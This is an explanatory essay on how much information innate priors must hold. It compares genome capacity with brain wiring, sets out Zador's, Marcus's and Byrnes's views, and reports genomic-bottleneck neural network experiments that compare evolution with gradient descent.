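# How much must be innate: the information content of priors, and evolution compared with gradient-based learning

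## Bits, priors, genomes and the two processes being compared

Every system that learns from experience begins with something it did not learn. An animal begins with its genes and the nervous system that grows under their influence. An artificial neural network begins with an architecture (the plan of its units and connections), a learning rule and a set of initial connection strengths, or weights. The old dispute over nature and nurture becomes quantitative when we ask how much information this starting point must hold and how much learning it can save. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often approach this question by comparing natural selection, which produced the starting points of animals, with gradient descent, which trains nearly all modern neural networks.

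Web-building in spiders and reading in humans lie near opposite ends of the range from innate to learned. A young orb-weaving spider can build a web as soon as it leaves the egg sac, and practice seems to matter little. *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains* (Quesada-Hidalgo, Eberhard and Barrantes, 2021) compared the webs of *Leucauge argyra* spiderlings confined in cylinders as narrow as 9 millimetres with those of adults in similarly tight quarters. The lightest spiderlings weighed about 0.1 milligrams. For 16 of the 17 features measured, spiderlings and adults responded to the available space in much the same way. The hatchling therefore has rules for fitting a web to a site, not just a fixed pattern to repeat.

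A child needs years of growth and then lessons before it can read. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, which Ventura (2014), in *Let's face it*, considers too short a time for a brain system for written words to have evolved, so reading must draw on older systems for vision and language. Yet all literate adults have a patch of visual cortex specialised for strings of letters. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, tracked how this patch forms by scanning ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. Ventura attributes the patch's consistent location to properties that the tissue had before any reading began. Children have no innate knowledge of letters, but their brains already have many properties that reading can use.

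### Bits, descriptions and priors

A bit is the information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes ten bits, and picking one out of N takes log₂ N. There are 2^10,000 strings of 10,000 binary digits, so someone who knows nothing else about a string needs 10,000 bits to specify it.

Some strings need far fewer. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line program with a loop prints all 10,000 digits, and the program has only about 43 characters, or some 340 bits at eight bits a character. Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a stated code. Copied out digit by digit, this string has a description length of 10,000 bits; in the programming language, 340 bits are enough. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length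 of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the string, U is a fixed general-purpose computer and p is any program that makes U print x.

A record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of strings have a description k or more bits shorter than themselves. For example, fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

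The length of a string's shortest description depends on the language used. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that a language can be designed to give any one string, however complex, an arbitrarily short description. For any two general-purpose languages, the difference in length never exceeds a constant that is the same for every string, though this constant may be large compared with the description of a short string. No program can find the shortest description of every string. The 340-bit loop proves that the patterned string needs no more than 340 bits, but someone may yet find a shorter program. A genome is also a description in a particular language, and turning it into an animal takes a living egg cell and the chemistry of development. A count of DNA letters leaves out whatever that machinery contributes.

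A prior is the weight a learner gives to each hypothesis before it sees data. Suppose a learner sees the first 5,000 digits of the patterned string and has to predict the rest. If its prior gives equal weight to all 2^10,000 strings, all continuations remain equally likely after it sees those digits, and it guesses the next digit correctly half the time. If its prior instead weights each string in proportion to 2^(−K), where K is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, the learner will continue with 0001. Priors can be converted into description lengths, and vice versa. Under the code that matches a given prior, a hypothesis of probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1,024 takes ten bits.

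Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. The term is broader than "prior", since an explicit prior is only one source of inductive bias. Another is a network's design. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so what they learn about an edge in one corner also applies in the others.

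A learner needs some such bias. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved a "no free lunch" theorem in 1996, which shows that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right when averaged over all possible ways of sorting things into two classes. Goldblum and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute the common conclusion that each subject needs its own specially built learner. Nearly all the problems in Wolpert's average are as patternless as coin tosses, while real data compress well. In their experiments, networks designed for images could also compress the labels in tables of data with no spatial structure, and language models with random, untrained weights already favoured simple sequences over complex ones. The theorem does not determine how many bits a learner's prior must hold. A general preference for simplicity takes little space to state and helps with many subjects, but it would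 not enable a spider to build a web on its first day.

### The genome beside the wiring diagram

The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes 2 bits, so the genome takes 6.4×10⁹ bits, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes. *The complete sequence of a human genome*, published by the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium in 2022, reports 3.055 billion base pairs without the Y chromosome, or 0.76 gigabytes. These figures are upper limits on the genome's information content, because repetitive DNA can be compressed, like the string of 0001s. *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome* reports that 53.9% of the consortium's sequence is repetitive. A later section discusses how much of the genome has been shaped by selection.

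A brain's wiring diagram, written out connection by connection, is far longer than the genome, but how much longer depends on the code. De Domenico (2025), in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, compares two codes for a human brain with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synaptic connections. A table with a yes-or-no entry for every pair of neurons takes 10²² bits. Nearly all the entries would be "no", so a list of only the existing connections is shorter. With 64-bit numbers for the neurons, that list takes 1.3×10¹⁶ bits. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, uses a more compact code. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so 10¹⁴ connections take 3.7×10¹⁵ bits. For the cortex alone, with about 10¹⁰ neurons, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues estimate at least 10¹⁵ bits in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*.

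The choice of code changes the estimate by many orders of magnitude, but even the lowest of these figures is more than 100,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador says the genome falls short of specifying the whole brain by six orders of magnitude or more. That is slightly too high, because the numbers in the paper give a factor of about 600,000.

By contrast, the genome of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* could hold a yes-or-no table of the connections between its neurons about 2,000 times over. Its roughly 10⁸ base pairs can hold 2×10⁸ bits, as Shuvaev and colleagues calculate, while a full table for its 302 neurons takes only 9×10⁴, times a small factor for the strengths of the connections. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human cortex has about 30 million times as many neurons as the whole worm. Worms of an inbred strain also have largely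 the same wiring, so their genes could in principle work as a lookup table, though the spare capacity doesn't prove that they do.

The spider falls in between. Quesada-Hidalgo and colleagues estimate that a hatchling of a species closely related to *L. argyra* has roughly 123,000 neurons, based on dividing the volume of the layer of cell bodies by the volume of an average cell body. A yes-or-no table of connections between that many neurons takes 1.5×10¹⁰ bits. Miller, Zimin and Gordus (2023), in *Chromosome-level genome and the identification of sex chromosomes in Uloborus diversus*, sequenced a different orb-weaver and found 2.15 billion base pairs, or 4.3×10⁹ bits, two thirds of them in repeats. A genome of that size is too small for the table but might fit a list of connections. At 17 bits per connection, it could hold about 2,000 connections for each neuron if it held nothing else, but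 it must also encode the rest of the spider. Wiring rules are therefore the more likely basis of the web, though the arithmetic does not prove this for spiders as it does for mammals.

By these figures, the human genome is too small to list the cortex's connections one by one, but it could generate them by rule. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe, 2022) distinguishes the information needed to describe a structure from the information needed to generate it, which is its Kolmogorov complexity and may be smaller by many orders of magnitude. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", from Shuvaev and colleagues, wires a grid of any size. Specifying an arbitrary wiring diagram takes 10¹⁵ bits, so the genome's 6.4×10⁹ bits can specify only a vanishing fraction of the possible diagrams. The brain's wiring therefore has to be highly regular,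 apart from what chance and experience add.

Random variation in development adds a good deal of information to the final wiring, so the genome alone is not enough to predict it, as De Domenico notes. Experience may add less than one would expect. Von der Malsburg and colleagues cite an estimate that people take 1 to 2 bits per second into permanent memory, or a few gigabits over a long life. If that is even roughly right, genes and memories together fall far short of 10¹⁵ bits, and most of the information in an exact list of one person's synapses probably records chance details that don't affect behaviour. Shuvaev and colleagues and, more recently, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) tested in artificial networks whether a short code can generate wiring that is good at a task. The next section describes their results.

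### Selection, gradient descent and nested loops

In natural selection, a gene variant that helps its carriers leave more offspring tends to become more common in the next generation. Mutation and recombination (the reshuffling of parental genes) keep supplying new combinations, whether or not they are useful. In the simplest case, where each individual carries one copy of a gene and luck plays no part, a variant that yields 1% more offspring multiplies its odds by 1.01 each generation and takes about 460 generations to rise from 1% of the population to half. Zador compares the process to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a score for its behaviour rather than from examples of the right answer. In evolution, the score is the number of offspring, a single figure for a whole life. Selection affects the brain's wiring only indirectly, by changing which genes are common and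 therefore the rules by which the brain grows.

Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network directly. It needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little, and the list of all these rates is the gradient. Every step then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss:

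new w = old w − η × (rate of change of the loss with w)

where η is a small step size. With a single weight w, a loss of (w − 3)² and a start at w = 0, the rate is −6; with η = 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and so on towards 3. A large model does the same for billions of weights at once, and estimates the loss at each step from a small batch of examples. Mutations arise without any such calculation. Shuvaev and colleagues describe evolution as an optimisation that makes no use of a gradient, slow and inefficient, which succeeded because it ran on enormous numbers of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. How far the contrast holds up mathematically is the subject of a later section.

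In animals, evolution and learning form two nested loops. The outer loop, evolution, slowly sets up a learner, and the inner loop is the faster learning within each life. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* models this with neural networks. Each network inherits its initial weights, and its fitness depends on how well it performs after a period of learning. Selection therefore favours initial weights that are good starting points for learning, whether or not they perform well before it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses that in most species, what animals learn during their lives is lost when they die, and each generation passes on only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits.

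The behavior of a language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, is shaped at three levels, whereas an animal's is shaped at two. Engineers first choose the architecture, the learning rule and the data. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, then sets the weights by gradient descent. Finally, the trained model can learn a new task from examples in its context, the text it is processing, without changing its weights. Writers who compare language models with animals match up these levels in three ways.

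| Evolution matches | A lifetime matches | The genome matches |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing separate; training covers both | The trained weights |
| The design of the training setup | Training | The architecture, learning rule and initial weights |
| Training | Learning inside the model's context | The trained weights |

Each row has defenders. Zador suggests that training networks on labelled examples could be called "supervised evolution" about as accurately as supervised learning, which fits the top row. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* treats a person's first two decades as a pretraining run, as in the middle row. The choice of row determines whether to compare the genome's 0.8 gigabytes with a file of trained weights, which for a large language model runs to hundreds of gigabytes or more, or with the much shorter code that starts the training run.

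## The view that much of an animal's competence is encoded in its genome

If a genome corresponds to a file of trained weights, as in the top row of the table above, then most of an animal's competence is in place before it has any experience. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, takes this view of most animals. The psychologist Gary Marcus holds a related view of humans, and concludes from it that AI systems need more built-in structure. Both accept that animals learn, but they think that evolution produced most of an animal's competence and that learning within a life builds on circuits that already function.

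### Behaviour without teaching

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Zador starts with the amount of data a child could collect. One visual question-answering system trained on more than ten million questions and their correct answers. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for almost a year to hear as many answers. Since no child does this, many AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, have concluded that children learn mainly from unlabelled experience, which is far more plentiful. Zador accepts that the brain may have a better algorithm for such learning than any engineer has found, but many animals have too little time to benefit from it. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt from the start. In the slides for a lecture, Zador concludes that "Animal learning is no better than machine learning."

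Early competence could still come from very fast learning or from parents, so the most telling experiments remove these influences. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Zador notes that pups raised by foster mothers of another species grow up to dig like their biological parents. In Harvard MCB's *Innate or Earned?*, the neuroscientist Dániel Barabási describes raising zebrafish larvae with his colleagues under an anaesthetic that kept the larvae's brains silent throughout development. After the drug washed out, the fish performed visually guided behaviours at near-normal levels, although they had had no practice and their neurons had had no chance to adjust to each other's signals.

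The evidence on humans is thinner, partly because, as Barabási points out, human brains complete much of their development after birth. A skill that appears at six months may have matured without being learned, as teeth do. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, cites experiments in which newborns distinguished speech from closely matched artificial sounds, and fetuses late in pregnancy distinguished face-like patterns from the same patterns upside down. These results suggest that humans start life with some preferences about what to attend to. They are far from showing that most human competence is innate, and neither Marcus nor Zador claims it is. Zador calls humans an outlier that spends more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

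Zador also explains why selection should favour early competence. Suppose the young of one species start life at 98% of their adult performance, while those of a competitor start at 50% and need a month to catch up. If the adults are equally good, the first species wins, because more of its young survive the month and they can breed sooner. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues simulated such a contest by making the risk of death at each moment proportional to an individual's error rate. Within several dozen generations, individuals with high innate performance had replaced those that had to learn everything. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long. Zador's partial explanation, in his earlier paper, is that animals that combine instinct with learning may end up better adapted than those that rely on instinct alone when conditions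 change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

Many skills have both innate and learned parts. A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location. Rat pups form a map from these cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so they seem to inherit the tendency to make maps and then form a new map for each environment. Zador describes the inherited part as scaffolding. He suggests that the language areas of the human brain may likewise provide a scaffold that lets children quickly learn the grammar and vocabulary of their language.

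### The dispute over built-in structure in AI

Marcus treats the cognition of any agent, natural or artificial, as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. The formula works well as a checklist, though nobody can calculate anything with it. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Some a has to remain because of the "no free lunch" theorem. Marcus counts learning mechanisms among the innate ingredients, so he doesn't see a large role for learning as evidence against innateness. In *5 myths about learning and innateness* (2022), he calls it a myth that the more things are learned, the less innateness we need.

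One of Marcus's test cases is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. In 2017 DeepMind announced that the program had reached superhuman skill at the board game Go "tabula rasa", with no examples of human play. Marcus objects that DeepMind had built in a great deal, including the rules of the game, a procedure for searching through possible moves and replies, convolutional layers, and a way of exploiting the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had neither rules nor search, and Marcus infers that the extra structure accounts for part of AlphaGo Zero's success. That is plausible, but he had no direct comparison and only suspected that the Atari system would have failed at Go.

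In October 2017, LeCun and Marcus debated the question *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* at New York University. Marcus proposed ten candidates for innate structure, most of them related to representation. When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, asked about the list, LeCun suggested that none of the ten needed to be innate in an AI system.

A few months later, LeCun discussed his reasons with the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning. See (2018) reports in *Deep learning structure and innate priors* that both men thought some structure was necessary, but Manning called it a "necessary good" and LeCun a "necessary evil". LeCun objected that any built-in assumption is wrong for at least some of the data. He also said that a network without such constraints would work just as well after longer training. If so, built-in structure saves time and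 data without raising the level a system can finally reach. A newborn colt would still need that structure because it has little of either, even if an engineer with plenty of both might not.

The number of bits became an explicit issue in December 2019, when Marcus debated the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. According to *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020), Bengio did not object to building in convolution, since it takes only "three lines of code", but he was uneasy about priors that would take more than a few bits to specify. Three lines of code already take several hundred bits, so he was using "a few" loosely. Marcus replied that he "wouldn't worry so much about the bits", because more than 90% of human genes are active in brain development and computers have gigabytes of memory to spare. He thinks engineers should ask which priors would best help a system learn, whatever their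 length.

Marcus is right that the bits take little space to store, but they also have to be found. An engineer may not know which assumptions about objects or causes are correct, and a wrong one can do lasting harm, as LeCun warned. Evolution found its priors through the survival and death of individuals. Later sections estimate how much learning a bit of prior knowledge saves and how fast selection can accumulate such bits.

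Language models released since 2020 have weakened Marcus's case that AI would need innate frameworks for space, time and causality. His main evidence was the failures of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that couldn't keep track of where someone had left their laundry. Later models with the same general design and vastly more training routinely answer such questions correctly. Their success is little evidence about what animals inherit, because the models learned from a large part of everything humans have written, which no animal could do.

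### What a small genome can and cannot specify

Since a list of the brain's connections is so much longer than the genome, it is tempting to conclude that the genome is too small to supply much competence, so the brain must learn nearly everything. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the genome's size limits the Kolmogorov complexity of what it builds, and not the length of the finished product when someone writes it out. If B is a finished brain, then

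K(B) ≤ K(G) + K(D) + K(E) + K(R) + a small overhead

where G is the genome, D is the rest of the machinery of development, E is everything that the environment contributes and R is the outcome of chance events. Suppose that an animal develops in the dark with no input and no luck involved. Its brain can then be no more complex than its genome and egg cell together, but it can have any number of synapses.

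A short description can specify a very long computation. A commenter on the essay *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* gives the example of the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the simple computing machine of a given size that runs longest before it stops. The winner among machines with five internal states and two symbols runs for 47,176,870 steps. Its table of instructions has ten entries with 24 options each, so about 46 bits are enough to specify it.

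The genome's size also doesn't directly limit how useful its information can be, since most of the bits in an exact list of synapses probably make no difference to behaviour. Another commenter on the same essay estimates that at least 99.999% of the information in a human brain comes from the environment or builds up during development. That may be correct as a count of bits, but it doesn't establish how much of the brain's competence comes from genes. That depends on how well an animal performs with the genetic contribution alone, which experiments like the one on zebrafish come much closer to measuring than any comparison of amounts of information.

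The genome's limited capacity does require regular wiring, because many of its bits have to be used more than once. If the same genes wire two areas of the cortex, the two areas must be wired similarly unless something outside those genes makes them differ. Zador points out that the visual and auditory areas are wired in much the same way.

Low Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't prove that a skill is innate, because the measure doesn't count how long a program takes to run. One of Zador's examples of a compact rule is to find the network that best plays Go, given the game's rules. A program that trains a network through self-play needs no outside data, and its random numbers can come from a short seed. The program is therefore a short description of the trained weights, even though the network's skill is learned. A small genome could likewise produce either a brain that works at birth or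 one that needs years of practice.

### Wiring rules

Biologists have long compared DNA to a recipe rather than a blueprint. A contribution to Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002) credits the image to Richard Dawkins and asks how some 35,000 genes (the estimate then; it is now nearer 20,000) could assemble a brain with tens of billions of neurons. Part of the answer is that neurons carry surface molecules by which growing fibres recognise suitable partners. A few kinds of molecule, in different combinations, can label a great many cells.

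*Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* turns this idea into a simple model. Each neuron has a binary label whose digits show whether particular molecules are present. A wiring rule connects all neurons whose labels fit one pattern to all neurons whose labels fit another. With five digits there are 32 possible neurons. The pattern 101XX, where X means "either", fits four of them, and 110XX fits four others, so one rule connecting the two groups makes 16 connections. Each of the rule's ten positions holds 0, 1 or X, so the rule takes about 16 bits in total. Listing the 16 connections individually, with five bits for each end, takes 160 bits.

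The saving grows with the size of the brain. Labels of 37 digits are enough to tell 10¹¹ neurons apart, and a rule for them still takes only about 117 bits, whether it makes ten connections or a trillion. But a rule that makes a trillion connections cannot set any one of them individually. This raises the question of whether circuits built from such coarse rules can do anything as specific as recognising an object or running. *Complex computation from developmental priors*, a 2023 paper by Barabási, Taliesin Beynon and colleagues, addresses this question by improving a network's wiring rules instead of its individual weights. Shuvaev and colleagues tested a similar idea, as described below.

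### The environment as a second inheritance

A genome can also need less information when development relies on regularities in the environment. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, have made this argument since around 1990. *The Second Law of Thermodynamics Is the First Law of Psychology* (Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett, 2003) describes organisms as inheriting both genes and environmental regularities. Gravity, daylight and a mother's care recur in every generation, so selection can favour genes that produce a working animal only in their presence. Genes adapt to a regularity such as gravity, which does not change in response.

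The genome then has to supply only K(B | E) bits of information, the length of the shortest program that outputs the brain when it can consult the environment as it runs. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* compares the environment to a programming language's standard library, whose ready-made routines a short program can call. In its example, parents everywhere reliably show their children pictures of bears. A few genes that make children attend to these pictures would then be enough to give everyone a detailed concept of a bear, though nothing in the DNA describes one.

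Most people would call this learning, as the author concedes. Much of the disagreement between nativists and their critics concerns such cases, in which the details come through the senses but the genes ensure that nearly everyone acquires them. What happens when the environment changes matters more than the label. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed some sixty years ago that abnormal visual input early in life permanently alters a cat's visual cortex. Its development evidently depends on normal visual experience, which nearly every kitten has.

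Other abilities depend surprisingly little on experience. Tooby and colleagues cite Steven Gaulin's work on voles that had spent their whole lives in cages 4,000 times smaller than a normal home range. These voles found their way as well as their wild-caught parents, and the males outperformed the females by as much as they do in the wild, so the males' advantage can't come from ranging more widely. The voles had still seen and moved about in a small space, so the experiment shows only that they didn't need practice on the scale of their natural range.

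### A genome for an artificial network

Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether a short set of rules can specify a network that performs a task well before any training on it. They used a phenotype network, or p-network, to do the task and a much smaller genomic network, or g-network, to generate the p-network's weights. Every neuron in the p-network has a binary label, as in the wiring-rule model. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it once for every pair of neurons produces all of the p-network's weights.

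The aim is to find a genome G that makes this quantity small:

J = E₀(G) + λ H(G)

E₀(G) is the p-network's error before any training of its own, H(G) is the information in the genome, and λ sets the penalty per bit. In practice, the researchers fixed the g-network's size and then reduced the error as far as they could.

Their simplest task was to recognise handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST. The p-network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, 800 neurons in a middle layer and ten outputs, with 636,010 adjustable numbers, or parameters, in all. The labels had ten digits each. Training went round the following cycle 500 times:

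1. The p-network trains briefly on the task, using 10,000 images.
2. The g-networks (a separate one for each set of weights) train to reproduce the p-network's new weights from the neurons' labels.
3. The g-networks generate a complete set of weights, which is only an approximation of the trained ones.
4. The p-network starts the next round from these generated weights.

What the p-network learns in step 1 is kept only if the g-networks can express it as a rule. Over many rounds, the process should therefore settle on solutions that work well and have a short description.

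With random weights, a p-network classifies 10% of the digits correctly, which is chance, and full training raises this to about 98%. A genome of 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the p-network has, generated a network that scored 94% with no further training. At 1,038-fold compression, the generated network still scored 79%. Shuffling the weights of a generated network reduced its initial score to chance, so the genome must have captured where the strong and weak connections go, not just their proportions.

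The group then repeated the procedure on harder tasks. One used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and airplanes. The others used reinforcement learning, in video games and in HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal must run forward by applying forces to its joints.

| Task | Compression | Before training on the task | Fully trained, no genome |
|---|---|---|---|
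| MNIST digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider (Atari game) | up to about 3,500-fold | nearly the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | – |

HalfCheetah gave the most interesting result, despite the modest compression. Networks that learned it from random weights often found odd ways to move, such as tumbling on their heads or gliding along on their backs, that earned about as much reward as running. Networks generated from a genome used only conventional gaits. When gravity was raised by half, both kinds of network did badly at first. Those generated from a genome recovered within several hundred attempts, while the others took much longer, apparently because they had to unlearn their odd gaits. A compact genome seems to have favoured solutions that also work elsewhere, as Zador's theory predicts. However,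 the main HalfCheetah comparison used only four training runs.

### How far the experiment supports the theory

The experiment shows that a description hundreds of times shorter than a network's list of weights can be enough for good performance from the start, which answers the objection that a small genome must mean little innate ability. It doesn't show that the same holds at the scale of a brain. The human genome is several hundred thousand times smaller than a list of the brain's connections, and 92-fold compression already lowered accuracy on photographs by 13 percentage points.

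Shuvaev and colleagues expect larger networks to compress better. Each doubling of the number of neurons adds only one digit to their labels, so the smallest possible g-network grows with the logarithm of the p-network's size. But this is only the minimum needed to give every neuron its own label, and a g-network that small may not generate anything useful. Artificial networks also tend to be much larger than their tasks require. The paper mentions that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's connections with little loss of accuracy, so part of the compression may have come from removing weights that did nothing.

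The CIFAR-10 experiment did not support a second part of Zador's theory, his 2019 argument that innate structure lets animals learn very rapidly. Compression raised the networks' initial accuracy but did not change how fast they learned. When the researchers shifted the learning curves to begin at the same accuracy, the curves for networks with a genome matched those for networks that started from random weights. The researchers had not expected this. They concluded that a better start and faster learning may be separate advantages, and that selection probably favours both.

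They also tested whether a genome for one task helps with another, and found that it depended on what the genome passed on. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing instead of digits. A network from the digit genome learned Fashion-MNIST somewhat more slowly than one with random weights. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the digit task, which does little to make a network learn general properties of images.

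Transfer from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, went better. A genome for the whole network cut the training time from about 20 passes through the data to one. A direct copy of all the trained weights did equally well, though it contained 92 times as many numbers. The genome did better than a direct copy only when the researchers transferred the early layers, which detect simple visual features, and started the rest at random. When they transferred only the first layer, the new network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes with the genome, compared with 4.8 with a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than no transfer at all. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) credits this kind of compression with "allowing networks to generalize effectively", which is too generous because the method hindered learning on images of clothes.

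Zador goes further and suggests that the genome's small capacity may itself be an advantage. It could act as a regulariser, a constraint that favours simple solutions and so keeps a learner from fitting accidents of its data. He notes that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long as ours, and reasons that if ours could have been much larger, its small capacity may be "a feature rather than a bug". The HalfCheetah result fits this idea. The lungfish is weaker evidence, because a longer genome may consist largely of repeats and need not hold more instructions for wiring. The limit on those instructions may be the rate at which selection can add and maintain them, rather than the space available.

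The experiment differs most from biology in how the researchers found their genomes. They used gradient descent to train both the g-network and the p-network. Inheritance was also Lamarckian, since what a p-network learned in one generation shaped the genome of the next. Animals have no known way of writing the strengths of their synapses back into their DNA. The researchers respond that ordinary selection can have a similar effect over time. If individuals that learn a behaviour quickly leave more offspring, genes that supply part of the behaviour in advance will spread, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. This argument is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. The results show that compact genomes for these tasks exist, but not whether mutation and selection would find them.

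### Chance and repetition in later models

*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) cites an experiment in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) used an evolutionary search instead of gradients to adjust the probabilities with which different types of neuron connect to their neighbours. The resulting networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses as real ones do, could carry out basic computations and control movement without learning. This shows that blind variation and selection can find useful wiring rules, at least in small systems.

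The model also allows for the random variation of real development, whereas the g-network of Shuvaev and colleagues always builds the same network from the same genome. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, by Lachi, Huang and colleagues, combined the two approaches. Its genome sorts neurons into types and stores two numbers for each pair of types, the average strength of a connection and how much that strength varies. Development then uses these numbers to draw each connection at random. Two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million connections between them, but with 20 types in each layer the genome needs 800 numbers.

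On both MNIST and CIFAR, the deterministic genome gave better innate performance under light compression, and the random one did better under heavy compression. Lachi and colleagues suggest that chance may therefore be especially useful to animals with large brains. In tasks that involved movement, however, the random networks did worse than ordinary ones even without compression, when they had as many types as neurons. They earned about 45% of an ordinary network's reward on HalfCheetah and about 75% on a similar task with a four-legged "ant". Performance fell sharply with fewer than about 16 types.

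The variation may benefit a population even where it harms some individuals. The researchers drew 100 ants from one genome and tested each with its normal body and with longer legs. The ants' networks differed widely in how well they coped with each body. When conditions change unpredictably, this variation raises the chance that at least some offspring will do well, without any change in the genes.

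The latest model in this line, from *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, includes another feature of real brains, their many repeated circuits. It is a chain of identical modules of 20 to 80 neurons each. In one task, it receives a stream of binary digits and reports whether the last n contain an odd or even number of ones, for every n up to some maximum N. Each time it learns one length, it gains a copy of the original module for the next. A small g-network generates each connection between successive modules from the positions of the two neurons it joins and the number of the module.

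Without a g-network, the number of parameters to train grows in proportion to N and to the square of the module's size. For N = 40 and modules of 80 neurons, the links between modules alone have about 240,000 weights. With a g-network, the number of parameters hardly changes as N increases, because the same small network generates every link. Networks with modules of fewer than 60 neurons also withstood random disturbances of these links better when a g-network had generated them, but the reduction in parameters was limited when modules were small.

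The g-network generated very similar links across modules, while links trained directly had nothing in common from one module to the next. A genome would be expected to save space in this way, by reusing the same instructions. The experiment is less informative about behaviour at birth, since the connections that produce the system's answers still had to be learned from examples, and the g-network itself was again trained by gradient descent.

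## The view that the genome specifies a learner and its rewards

In the last of these models, a compact genome generated the links between modules, but the network still had to learn its answers from examples. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks the genome similarly builds most of the human brain as a learning machine that is useless at first. He thinks it also builds a much smaller set of circuits that work from birth and supply the rewards and other signals from which the larger part learns. This fits the middle row of the earlier table, in which evolution corresponds to the design of a training setup. When CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, asked why people so often compare the two processes, Byrnes replied that evolution is mostly designing a within-lifetime learning algorithm, searching over both brain architecture and reward functions.

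### A brain in two parts

Byrnes says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance and become useful only through learning. His essay *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, compares such a part to a neural network with random weights and to a blank flash drive. He thinks the cortex (including the hippocampus), the striatum beneath it, and the cerebellum at the back of the head all learn from scratch. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10%. Byrnes estimates the total at more than 90%. His earlier figure was 96%, but in 2024 he removed the thalamus and the pallidum because they seemed to be only partly devoted to learning.

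He calls these structures the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, is the Steering Subsystem. In *Two subsystems*, he compares its contents to "business logic", a programmers' term for code that meets specific practical requirements. One rule is to get goosebumps when cold. Another is to respond to a food shortage by feeling hungry, starting to reward the cortex for finding food, and reducing fertility. Some of the Steering Subsystem's circuits act without learning. Mice have one that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, often a diving bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Other circuits train the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks squirrels and humans have broadly similar cortices, and that squirrels learn to bury nuts while humans learn to seek status mainly because their brainstems reward different things.

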